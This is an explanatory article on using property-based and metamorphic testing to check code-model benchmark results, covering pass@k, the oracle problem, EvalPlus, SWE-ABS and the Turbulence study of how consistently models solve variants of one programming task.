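# Property-based and metamorphic testing of code-model evaluations: do scores hold across variants of a task?

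## What are property-based and metamorphic testing, and what do they test here?

A coding benchmark is a collection of programming tasks used to measure how well a language model writes code. The model is given a written description of each task and writes a program, which the benchmark's software runs on a set of unit tests. Each unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program must return. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its task, and the model's pass rate is the share of tasks for which its program is correct. Most benchmarks contain only one version of each task, with one wording and one set of values. Property-based testing and metamorphic testing, which software engineers developed around 2000 to find bugs in ordinary programs, use families of related cases instead. Researchers now apply both methods to coding benchmarks to check the programs that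 models write and to check whether a model's score holds when a task changes slightly.

HumanEval, a set of hand-written problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), shows how the scoring works in detail. A model's answer can differ from one run (one independent attempt at a task) to the next, so the paper's measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs passes. Evaluators collect n runs per task, 200 in that paper, count the c runs that pass, and calculate

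pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks, and for k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. Codex-12B, a model in the same paper, solved one of the example problems with probability 0.17 in a single run. With 34 passes in 200, pass@1 is 0.17 and pass@10 is about 0.85, so the figure for a single task depends heavily on how many tries the evaluator allows.

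Only the runs are repeated here, while the task keeps the same wording, values and test suite. One task in Turbulence, a benchmark from Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson's *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, is to write a Python function that takes a list of integers and returns "the sum of all even integers from index p1 ...", or 0 if there are none. Specific numbers replace p1 and p2. (Python counts from 0, so index 1 is the second element.) A conventional benchmark would include this task with only one pair of values, such as 1 and 8.

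A model passes if its program is right on the lists in the test suite, but the program may still be wrong on other lists. Passing also doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded if the task had used 3 and 5 instead of 1 and 8, or had been worded differently. Raising k doesn't show this either, as Honarvar and colleagues point out, because pass@k describes repeated attempts at isolated questions.

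### The oracle problem

It is easy to produce more lists, or more versions of the question, but hard to tell whether each new output is correct. In software testing, whatever makes that decision is called an oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues trace to work by William Howden in 1978 (*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*). An oracle can be a list of expected outputs, a reference solution, a formal specification or a person who reads the results. The oracle problem arises when nobody can practically supply any of these. Chen, Kuo and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network (*Metamorphic Testing*, 2018). To confirm its answer directly, a tester would have to compare it with every other path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network.

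Even where an oracle exists, it can be a bad one. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Coding benchmarks have had problems with both. HumanEval judged programs by a handful of manual tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests, and pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% because the original tests had accepted wrong programs.

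SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real software projects, had the opposite fault. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, a subset that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject working solutions, though the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower. OpenAI had encouraged others to move to SWE-Bench Pro, but a later audit, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, put the share of broken tasks there at about 30%.

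Property-based and metamorphic testing do not require a full oracle. They check a condition that every correct program must satisfy, though some incorrect programs may satisfy it too.

### Property-based testing

A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input of a program. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, described a tool of that name that tests properties of programs in the language Haskell. Their first example is a function that reverses a list. One law it must obey concerns two lists joined end to end: reversing the joined list gives the same result as reversing each part and joining them in the opposite order. In Haskell, where ++ joins two lists, the law reads

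reverse (xs ++ ys) == reverse ys ++ reverse xs

The programmer writes this line as a small function that returns true or false, without having to work out the correct reversal of any list in advance. QuickCheck calls the function on 100 random pairs of lists, a number that Claessen and Hughes admit is rather arbitrary. It reports success if every result is true, and otherwise prints the input for which the law failed. When they deliberately misstated the law by leaving the two parts in their original order, QuickCheck refuted it on the first test with the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

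A generator is the procedure that draws the random inputs, and it determines how often each kind appears. Much of the paper shows how easily a careless generator can make a test worthless. One example tests the property that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves the list sorted. QuickCheck drew random lists, discarded the unsorted ones and reported 100 passes, but 43 of those cases were insertions into an empty list. In another run, only 19 cases involved a list with more than one element. Every list of length 0 or 1 is sorted, but only half the lists of length 2 are, so discarding unsorted lists leaves mostly short ones. A generator that builds sorted lists directly avoids this. In a larger case study, on a program that matches logical terms, over 95% of the relevant test cases were of one trivial kind until Claessen and Hughes wrote a better generator, which reduced the share to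 20–25%.

They also say that random testing works best when the test data follow the same distribution as the data the program will receive in use. Testers can then estimate the average time between failures. For a small reusable function, nobody knows that distribution, so QuickCheck lets the tester choose one. Benchmark designers face the same choice. For them, the distribution that matters is the target distribution, which is the mix of tasks on which an evaluation is meant to measure performance.

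A random input that breaks a property is often large and hard to read, so after a failure the tool can shrink it. It tries smaller inputs of a similar kind and keeps any that still fail, until it can go no further. The original QuickCheck lacked shrinking, which Claessen and Hughes report as an extension by a user, Andy Gill, but it later became a standard part of the tool. In the even-integers task, any correct solution returns an even number, because a sum of even integers is always even. Suppose a model's program for indices 1 to 8 doesn't leave out odd numbers, and the property fails on a list of thirty large integers. Shrinking could reduce the list to [0, 1], for which the program returns 1, making it easy to see that the program included an odd number in the sum.

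A property can fail because the property itself or the test-data generator is wrong, even when the program is correct. The errors Claessen and Hughes found were divided about evenly among generators, properties and programs.

### Metamorphic testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed building new tests from those a program has already passed, which testers usually have little further use for. One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to search. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly reports 25 in sixth place. If that is right, 18 must be in fifth place and 40 in seventh, so a tester can search for those next. The program has a bug that skips one element each time it moves to the upper half, so it finds 25 by luck but fails to find 18 or 40.

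Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, use the sine function as the prototypical example. Few people know the value of sin(12), but sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and compare the outputs. If the program returns −0.5366 for 12 and −0.5021 for π − 12, the difference is too large to be rounding error, so the tester knows that at least one output is wrong without knowing the correct value. Here 12 is called the source test case, π − 12 is the follow-up test case, and the rule that links their outputs is a metamorphic relation.

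Such a relation must involve at least two different inputs. Chen and colleagues note in their 2018 review that "sin x lies between −1 and 1" is a property of the sine function but not a metamorphic relation, because a single input is enough to check it. The relation does not have to be an equality. For example, adding a keyword to a web search should not increase the number of results.

A relation can expose an error but cannot establish that a program is right. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. Still, the 2018 review cites a study of six programs in which three to six diverse relations, on average, revealed at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could have detected. The review also describes a simple relation for compilers, which translate source code into a form a computer can run. If some lines of a program never execute on a given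 input, deleting them must not change what the compiled program does on that input. Researchers used this relation to find over 100 faults in two popular C compilers.

The two methods overlap. QuickCheck's law about joined lists is a metamorphic relation because it compares several calls of the same function. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020), a guide to writing properties, treats metamorphic properties as one of five approaches. The methods differ mostly in emphasis. Property-based testing relies on a random generator and can test any statement that a computer can check, while metamorphic testing requires a relation between executions, and the first input can come from any source.

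### The program level and the task level

Software engineers designed both methods to test programs. When a model writes the programs, the methods can also test the model, and the literature uses the same terms for both. At the program level, the evaluator varies the inputs to one program and judges that program. At the task level, the evaluator varies the tasks and judges the model, treating each task as an input and the whole program the model writes as the output. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are describing the task level when they suggest that a model should write functionally equivalent code after a task is reworded without changing its meaning.

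A task that comes from another task, or from a template, by a stated rule is a variant, and all the variants with one origin form a task family. Honarvar and colleagues call theirs a "question neighbourhood". An equivalent variant has different wording or code but the same meaning, so the same behaviour is correct. A parameter variant has different values, so the correct answer changes. For the even-integers task with indices 1 and 8, the possibilities look like this:

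| Change | What the evaluator judges | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number in the input list that lies outside indices 1 to 8 | One program | The sum stays the same |
| Reword the question and keep 1 and 8 (equivalent variant) | The model | The programs behave the same on every valid list |
| Ask for indices 3 to 5 instead (parameter variant) | The model | The question is about as hard as before, which is only an expectation |

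An evaluator could test the relation in the first row on the list [5, 2, 7, 4, 9, 6, 1, 8, 3, 10]. The even numbers from index 1 to index 8 are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so a correct program returns their sum, 20. If the evaluator changes the final 10 to 1000, the answer should still be 20. A program that runs one index too far returns 30 and then 1020, which violates the relation. A program that stops one index too early returns 20 both times, because the number it skips at index 8 is 3, which is odd. A different relation detects this error: swapping two numbers inside the range should not change the sum. If the evaluator swaps the 8 and the 3, the faulty program returns 12. Either violation proves that the program is wrong, but doesn't show how the model would do on its next run or on another question.

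In an equivalent variant, the question might become "add up every even number whose index is at least 1 and at most 8", and the rest of the task would stay the same. The original tests still apply. The programs written for the two versions may look different, for example if only one uses a loop, but they should return the same output for every valid list. If they disagree on any valid list, at least one of them is wrong, as with the sine function. If they agree, both may still contain the same mistake, so it helps to have tests as well.

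Unlike the sine program, a model involves chance, so it can write different programs for the same question. Zheng and colleagues note that this can happen even at settings that should always select the most likely output. A single disagreement therefore cannot show that the new wording caused the failure. Evaluators have to compare pass rates over many runs. The rates should match if the model responds to the meaning of the question rather than its phrasing. The rewording must also preserve the meaning. For example, "from the first to the eighth element" refers to indices 0 to 7, even if it sounds equivalent to the original wording.

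Parameter variants, by contrast, require different behaviour, so the tests must change with the question. A correct program for summing indices 1 to 8 gives the wrong answer for indices 3 to 5. Strict relations can still be written between variants. For any list, the sum for 1 to 8 must equal the sum for 1 to 4 plus the sum for 5 to 8. But such a relation only checks whether the programs are correct, which the tests already do. An evaluator wants to know whether the model succeeds equally often with different values, and the rules of arithmetic don't imply that it will.

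Honarvar and colleagues justify the comparison by intuition. The questions in a neighbourhood differ only in their values, so they should be equally difficult, and it seems implausible to them that a model that can truly reason would solve the task for many pairs of indices but not for 100 and 200. The argument is persuasive for that pair but weaker for some others that a template can produce. Another Turbulence task asks for all elements "from index 0 to index 1, both exclusive". No index lies between 0 and 1, so the correct function always returns an empty list. Honarvar and colleagues include this case on purpose, to test whether models can follow unusual instructions, and they grant that a human developer would be unlikely to write it. A model that fails here and succeeds with indices 2 and 9 may have no trouble extracting part of a list. It may have assumed that the request was a mistake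 and answered the question that the user probably meant. Equal difficulty is therefore an empirical claim about each template and its values, and a gap between parameter variants counts against the model only to the extent that the claim is true.

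## How do generated inputs change the verdict on a single program?

An easy mistake in the even-integers task is to add up the even numbers in the Python slice lst[1:8]. A slice excludes its end index, so this program covers indices 1 to 7 and misses index 8. The correct slice is lst[1:9].

A fixed test suite can miss the mistake. If its only input is [1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17], the faulty program passes because it returns 0, which is the correct sum. On [5, 2, 7, 4, 9, 6, 1, 3, 8, 10], the correct sum is 20, but the program returns 12 because it skips the 8 at index 8.

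Any list with a non-zero even number at index 8 exposes the fault. If a generator draws lists of ten integers from a wide range, about half of them qualify. In general, if each random input exposes a fault with probability p, then n independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/2 and n = 10 this is 1/1024, so ten random lists miss the fault about once in a thousand times.

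The result depends heavily on the generator. Suppose it draws lists of every length from 0 to 10 equally often. Only lists of length 9 or 10 have an index 8, so p drops to about 1/11, and ten lists miss the fault 39% of the time. A hundred lists would still almost always find it. But if a fault shows on only one input in 10,000, a hundred random inputs miss it 99% of the time.

Given a list of five numbers, a program that uses a slice adds up whatever is there, while one that reads lst[8] directly stops with an error. If the task doesn't specify how to handle short lists, the evaluator has to decide whether they are valid inputs before counting the error as a failure.

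### Three oracles for the same program

The simplest way to judge the program's output for a random list is to compare it with a reference solution's output for the same list. This exposes the faulty program as soon as a list has a non-zero even number at index 8. The method requires a correct solution, which most coding benchmarks already include.

Checking a property does not require a reference solution. One property from the previous section was that the result must be even. The faulty program always satisfies this property, because a sum of fewer even numbers is still even, so no number of random lists would expose the mistake.

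A metamorphic relation can expose the fault without the tester knowing the correct sum. If index 8 holds an even number, adding 2 to that number should raise the sum by 2. In the ten-number list above, the tester changes the 8 to a 10. A correct program's result rises from 20 to 22, while the faulty program returns 12 both times. However, the tester has to suspect a fault at the end of the range to choose this relation. A tool that picked one of the even numbers in the range at random would choose the one at index 8 only about one time in eight.

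| Oracle | What the evaluator supplies | Result for lst[1:8] | A wrong program that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | A correct program | Fails if index 8 holds a non-zero even number | One that errs only on inputs the generator rarely draws |
| Property: the result is even | A statement about one output | Always passes | One that returns 0 for every list |
| Relation: adding 2 to an even number at index 8 adds 2 to the sum | A rule about two outputs | Fails whenever index 8 holds an even number | One that adds 10 to the correct sum |

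A program that adds 10 to the correct sum passes both the property and the relation. The tester can rule it out by adding another property that requires the result to be 0 when every number from index 1 to index 8 is odd or zero. If the relation is also extended to all eight indices, every list has only one possible answer. Any list can be reached from one with only odd numbers and zeros in that range by repeatedly adding or subtracting 2, and the relation fixes how the sum changes at each step. The tester still checks these conditions only on the lists that the generator draws.

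Sorting has the same problem. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, point out that a sorting program can drop elements and still satisfy the property "the output is ordered". Even a program that always returns an empty list passes, since an empty list counts as ordered. The output must also be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements the same number of times. The permutation condition alone is also too weak, because a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together, the two conditions determine the sorted list.

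Even the right property catches a bug only if some generated input triggers it. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a sorting program that picks one element, sorts the smaller and larger ones separately, and drops any others equal to it. It turns [3, 3] into [3], which is ordered but not a permutation of the input. Only a list with a repeated number exposes this bug. If a generator draws ten numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, compared with nearly every list if it draws them from 1 to 10.

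Even with a perfect reference solution, a test needs good inputs. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the example of relu, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A program that always returns 0 agrees with the reference on every negative input. They found that poorly chosen random inputs inflated the estimated share of correct programs by 31 percentage points in KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write code for graphics processors.

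### What stronger tests did to benchmark scores

EvalPlus, the tool behind *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, applied the reference-solution approach to HumanEval in 2023. ChatGPT first wrote about 30 inputs per task that were meant to be difficult. The tool then altered them at random according to their type, for example by adding 1 to an integer or repeating an item in a list, until it had about 1,000 more. For 83 of the 164 tasks, the researchers also wrote conditions for a valid input, such as n > 0, so that no program failed on an input the task didn't allow. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1.

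GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the larger suite, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The ranking of some models also changed. On the original tests, WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT, and Phind-CodeLlama scored slightly lower. On the larger suite, both scored higher than ChatGPT, with WizardCoder-CodeLlama at 64.6%, a lead of only two tasks, and Phind-CodeLlama at 67.1%.

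Most of those 764 tests were redundant. The researchers cut the suite to about 16 tests per task by keeping tests that covered different parts of the reference solution, detected artificial bugs or had exposed wrong programs by other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this small suite, close to its 76.2% on the full one. When they chose tests only to run every branch of the reference solution at least once, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, barely below its original result. Running every branch of a program is evidently a weak check of whether its output is right.

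EvalPlus also found that 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, which serve as the oracle, were defective. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. With a faulty reference like this, generating more random dates makes a correct program more likely to disagree with the reference and fail.

Repository tasks such as those in SWE-bench are harder to test this way because the answer is a patch, a set of changes to a large project, and the changed code may take a database or a configuration as input rather than a list of numbers. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for two versions of SWE-bench and looked for patches that behaved differently from the reference patch. In one task, a function had to handle missing data in two inputs, x and y. The original test covered only the case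 where both had missing data, so a patch passed even though it failed when only x had missing data.

The researchers found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct. The new tests exposed 262 of these patches, and the researchers found the rest when they repaired the software that reads the test logs.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026), a later system by some of the same researchers, found far more. It strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 wrote new tests from the problem description, the reference patch and the existing tests, and loosened any that seemed to demand one particular implementation, such as the exact wording of an error message. Code analysis then identified lines that affect the patch or depend on it, and the model wrote tests for those that no test had reached.

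In the second, adversarial stage, the model writes patches that look plausible and pass the existing tests but contain a subtle mistake. Three models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the problem and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong patch still passes, the model writes a test that rejects it. If a patch with the same behaviour as the reference fails, the model relaxes the test that rejected it.

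Yu and colleagues then re-ran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. (An agent here is a model together with software that lets it run commands and edit files.) The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and the agents' scores fell by 14.6 percentage points on average. For the five agents that had been on top, the results were:

| Agent | Original score | Score with SWE-ABS tests | Rank |
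|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 → 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4 → 3 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5 → 6 |

The number of agents that changed rank exaggerates how much the order changed. Originally, only 12 of the 500 tasks separated first place from fifth, so small differences in the tests could reorder the list. All 30 agents changed position with the SWE-ABS tests, but 24 had already done so with UTBoost's, which lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average. The rank correlation between the old and new orders is a better measure, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.98 for UTBoost and about 0.8 for SWE-ABS, so the stronger SWE-ABS tests changed the order substantially, though agents near the top mostly stayed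 there.

Yu and colleagues read through all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that were too strict, because they required details of the reference patch that a correct alternative need not share. They corrected these tests by hand before calculating the figures above. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 15% of the patches, and the average drop is 11.2 points. This estimate is safer because it doesn't depend on the corrections, but it still depends on the same researchers having found every faulty test.

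Adding tests, even flawless ones, can only lower a score, because any solution the original tests reject still fails. According to OpenAI's audit, those tests reject some working solutions, so 62.2% isn't TRAE's true success rate either.

SWE-ABS searches for an input that breaks a plausible wrong patch, so it doesn't sample inputs at random either. This is a good way to find out whether a program is wrong on some input. In one example, a patch to the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches worked for text passwords but failed when the password was a number. The new test shows that these patches can fail, but not how often users would run into the problem. To estimate that, an evaluator would have to draw inputs from the distribution the program receives in use.

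### How well models write properties and generators

Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the program, so researchers have tried having models write them. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared properties with ordinary examples on 16 HumanEval tasks. In each task, the reference solution had a fault that only EvalPlus's larger suite had exposed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test. Properties and examples each detected 11 of the 16 faults, and together they detected 13.

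Individual cases show how much of this was due to the choice of inputs. For a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, the model wrote the very weak property that the result is never negative. The property test still detected the fault, because its generator drew inputs up to 100 and the program was too slow for the larger ones. The examples only went up to 35, where the program still finished in time. In another task, the program failed for zero and negative numbers. The examples caught this fault, but the property test missed it because the model's generator started at 1.

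Before counting detections, Tanaka and colleagues removed faulty tests, which made up 7 of 146 property tests (5%) and 48 of 468 examples (10%). Five of the 16 tasks had at least one faulty property test, and 12 had at least one faulty example. A benchmark normally requires a program to pass every test for a task, so even a correct program could have failed those tasks if the faulty tests had remained.

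Many of the remaining tests may be too weak to find many faults. Tests written by people have this problem too. In *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026), human-written properties for a library of blockchain programs detected on average only 31.7% of deliberately inserted faults.

PBT-Bench (Jing and colleagues, May 2026) measures the same ability in models on a larger scale. It has 100 problems built from 40 real Python libraries, with 365 inserted bugs that generic random inputs rarely trigger. An agent reads the library's documentation and writes tests with Hypothesis, a QuickCheck-style tool for Python. The agent gets credit for a bug if at least one test fails while the bug is present and passes once the researchers remove it.

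With instructions to write property-based tests, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. When the prompt only asked for a test that fails, Opus usually stopped after exposing one bug and found 39.3% overall. When the researchers told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification, without explaining what kinds of property to look for, it found 80.8%. So Opus could already write good property tests, and mainly needed to be asked for thorough ones.

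In a sample of failures under the property-testing prompt, the generator was the cause more often than the property. In 31% of cases the model had set Hypothesis to discard the inputs that trigger the bug, and in another 31% it had chosen a range that didn't include them. Claessen and Hughes warned about these mistakes in 2000. One of the hardest bugs appears only when a configuration file splits a single table into three or more separated parts, which a generator will hardly ever produce unless someone designs it to.

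The PBT-Bench score doesn't penalise false alarms. A test that checks for a wrong property fails with and without the bug, so it earns no credit. Measuring how often models report bugs that don't exist requires studies of real software.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, used an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 to test 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, ran the tests and examined each failure before reporting it. The prompt allowed only properties that the code explicitly claims to have. The agent produced 984 bug reports. From the 80% that a model had rated most convincing, the researchers drew 50 at random and judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval: 42% to 70%). They would have sent 32% to the developers. Of the 21 reports with the highest possible rating, 18 were valid.

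One genuine bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should only draw non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. One false alarm came from testing a date library for the reasonable property that Easter falls on a Sunday. The library violated this property for some years under the Julian calendar, but its maintainers said this was intended. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which reports were valid, so even people can find it hard to tell a bug from an unusual design. The same researchers later wrote in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that developers had already fixed several of the bugs.

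In the most recent study, from October 2026, Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including databases, compilers and the machine-learning library PyTorch. They compared it with Proptest-AI, a simpler method in which the model sees only the documentation and never runs its tests. Two researchers examined 30 distinct failures from each method and found that 9 of the agent's and 4 of Proptest-AI's were real. The difference could be due to chance with samples this small, but most of the failures examined from both methods were false alarms.

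This is compatible with Tanaka and colleagues' finding that 5% of property tests were faulty, because the two percentages have different denominators. Suppose a model writes 100 property tests for a mature program. Five check for a wrong property and fail, and two fail because of real bugs. Then 5% of the tests are faulty, but five of the seven failures are false alarms. The fewer bugs a program has, the larger the share of failures that come from faulty tests.

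Careful filtering can remove most of the false alarms. Naziri and colleagues had a model discard doubtful failures, then read and reproduced each bug themselves before reporting it. Of the 180 bugs they reported, developers confirmed 109, rejected 3 and had not yet responded to the rest. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, and the other 65 were new. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught errors or programs that hung. The rest were wrong results, which a tester cannot detect without an oracle.

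The study also shows which oracles a model uses when it can choose its own. In a sample of 500 tests, 54% checked a single call against a condition or an expected result, 19% compared the output with another implementation and 21% used a metamorphic relation. Only 1.5% tested nothing beyond whether the program crashed. In one test of the scheduling program cronie, the agent wrote a 92-line reference solution from the manual. It then found that a job due every second day, starting on Sunday, also appeared in the schedule for midnight on Monday.

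These results suggest that benchmarks should use a reference solution where a reliable one exists, and use properties and relations to check that solution. Models can already generate many of the tests, but someone has to confirm that correct programs pass them.

### From one program to the next task

All of these methods improve the verdict on a program that already exists. They can make an evaluator more certain that lst[1:9] is right for indices 1 to 8, but they cannot show whether the same model would write the correct lst[3:6] or the incorrect lst[3:5] for indices 3 to 5. The evaluator can only find out by asking the model that question too, which is why Turbulence gives every question template an oracle that works for all its values.

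## What does asking one question with many different values reveal?

Turbulence fills each question template with 100 sets of values and checks whether a model answers correctly for all of them. Honarvar and colleagues took the idea from contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and others proposed in 2020 for tests of language understanding. A contrast set contains small edits to a test item that usually change its correct answer. The first version of Turbulence, from 2023, covered five models, and the current one covers 22, all from 2024 or earlier.

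### From a template to a verdict

A question template is a task description with one or more parameters, p1 to pn, in place of specific values. Each parameter pi has a set Vi of values it may take, and the template has a constraint C, which is a condition on how the values combine. In the even-integers task both parameters are list indices, so the constraint excludes negative numbers and any pair in which p2 is smaller than p1. The task family of a template T contains every question that these rules allow:

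N(T) = { T(v1, …, vn) : each vi belongs to Vi, and C(v1, …, vn) is true }

Most of these families would be infinite, so the researchers limited numbers to three digits and had a parameter generator pick 100 members of each family. For some templates, they first chose a few values by hand to include edge cases. The generator adds random values and discards any set that breaks the constraint or repeats an earlier one. It starts from the same random seed each time, so every model receives the same questions.

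The tests have parameters too. The generator fills in 1 and 8 to turn the test template into unit tests for that question. One of them checks that the function returns 0 for a long list of odd numbers. Like the all-odd list in the previous section, this test can't expose the faulty slice `lst[1:8]`.

Each template also includes a reference solution, which for this task adds up the even numbers in lst[p1 : p2 + 1]. Another generator draws random lists, and Turbulence runs the model's program and the reference solution on each list. The program counts as correct if it is a valid Python function with the requested name and number of arguments, passes the unit tests and agrees with the reference solution on every random list.

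### Three scores for one family

Suppose an evaluator makes M variants from a template and runs the model R times on each. If ci is the number of correct programs for variant i, the three scores for the family are

accuracy = (c1 + c2 + … + cM) / (M × R)

correctness potential = (number of variants with ci ≥ 1) / M

consistent correctness = (number of variants with ci = R) / M

Accuracy is the share of all programs that are correct. Correctness potential is the share of variants that the model solves at least once, and consistent correctness is the share that it solves every time. The made-up results below show how these scores can differ for five variants of the even-integers task, with five runs each.

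| Indices in the question | Correct runs, model A | Correct runs, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 to 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 to 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 to 200 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Accuracy** | 17/25 = 0.68 | 17/25 = 0.68 |
| **Correctness potential** | 4/5 = 0.8 | 5/5 = 1 |
| **Consistent correctness** | 2/5 = 0.4 | 0/5 = 0 |

The two models are right equally often. Model B would be the better choice for a user who can run five programs and has tests to pick out a correct one. Model A is better for someone who takes the first answer and mostly asks questions like the first two. On a benchmark with only the question about 1 to 8, A would lead by 1.0 to 0.8, while on one with only the question about 0 to 1, B would lead by 0.6 to 0.

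Accuracy always lies between the other two scores, because each variant adds ci/R to accuracy, which is at least as much as it adds to consistent correctness and no more than it adds to correctness potential. Accuracy is pass@1 averaged over the family, and correctness potential is pass@R estimated from R runs, although Honarvar and colleagues present their scores as an alternative to pass@k. Their new contributions are averaging over variants of one question and requiring every run to succeed.

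Consistent correctness also depends heavily on the number of runs, R. If a model solves a variant in 80% of independent runs, it has a 33% chance of solving it in all five runs and an 11% chance of solving it in all ten. The researchers chose five runs because of cost, and their figures are comparable only with other results from five runs.

They also sort each family into one of four categories. A family is a perfect success if all the programs are correct and a perfect failure if none are. It is a stochastic failure if the model solves every variant at least once but makes some mistakes, as model B does. They are most interested in "inconsistent generalisation", in which the model solves some variants but fails at least one in all five runs, as model A does with 0 to 1.

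This last category is very broad. With 100 variants, it includes both a model that solves 99 every time and always fails the other, and a model that gets only one program right out of 500.

### What the 22 models did

The 60 templates cover lists, strings, sets, searching and simple mathematics, and a beginner or intermediate programmer should be able to solve them. Honarvar and colleagues wrote them from scratch and kept them off the internet until they had run the models, so that no model could have memorised the questions. With 100 variants per template and five runs per variant, each model wrote 30,000 programs at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 1,320,000 across all models. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The researchers compared each model's default setting with zero, at which a model should always choose the most likely next piece of text.

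GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B each had a median accuracy above 0.95 at both settings, but each also had between 9 and 14 templates whose scores were outliers. GPT-4o at temperature zero got 15.7% of its programs wrong. Because its median accuracy was above 0.95, it was wrong less than 5% of the time on the better half of the templates, so at least five-sixths of its errors must come from the other half.

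The table shows how many of the 60 templates fall into each category for four of the models. Command, an older model from Cohere, had the lowest scores in the study.

| Model | Temperature | Fully solved | Every variant solved at least once | Some variants never solved | No variant solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 26 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | Default | 13 | 26 | 19 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 27 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
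| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 18 | 11 | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0 | 27 | 0 | 28 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Default | 7 | 28 | 22 | 3 |
| Command | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 37 |
| Command | Default | 0 | 0 | 41 | 19 |

Across all 22 models and both settings, 17% of the results were perfect successes and 8% were perfect failures. In 19%, the model solved every variant at least once but not every time. In the remaining 56%, the model solved at least one variant and failed at least one other all five times.

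Setting the temperature to zero hardly changed the models' accuracy. GPT-4o's error rate was 15.7% at zero and 16.2% at the default, yet the number of templates it solved completely rose from 13 at the default to 26 at zero. This is because the five runs at temperature zero are nearly identical, so a variant tends to be either right all five times or wrong all five times.

For the same reason, five failures at temperature zero are little more evidence of a real gap than one failure. The default setting gives a better test, and at that setting GPT-4o still had 19 templates where it solved some variants and never solved others. A variant can also fail all five times by chance, and this is more likely to happen at least once among 100 variants.

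Temperature zero produced a meaningful gain in consistent correctness for seven of the 22 models, by the researchers' statistical criteria. GPT-4o isn't among them, even though it fully solved twice as many templates at that setting. Their test treats the scores at the two settings as unrelated samples, but both sets come from the same 60 templates, so comparing them template by template would have been more sensitive.

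Honarvar and colleagues recommend temperature zero when reliable and reproducible answers are critical, but answers can still vary at that setting. At temperature zero, GPT-4o wrote four correct programs and one incorrect one for a question about circular lists.

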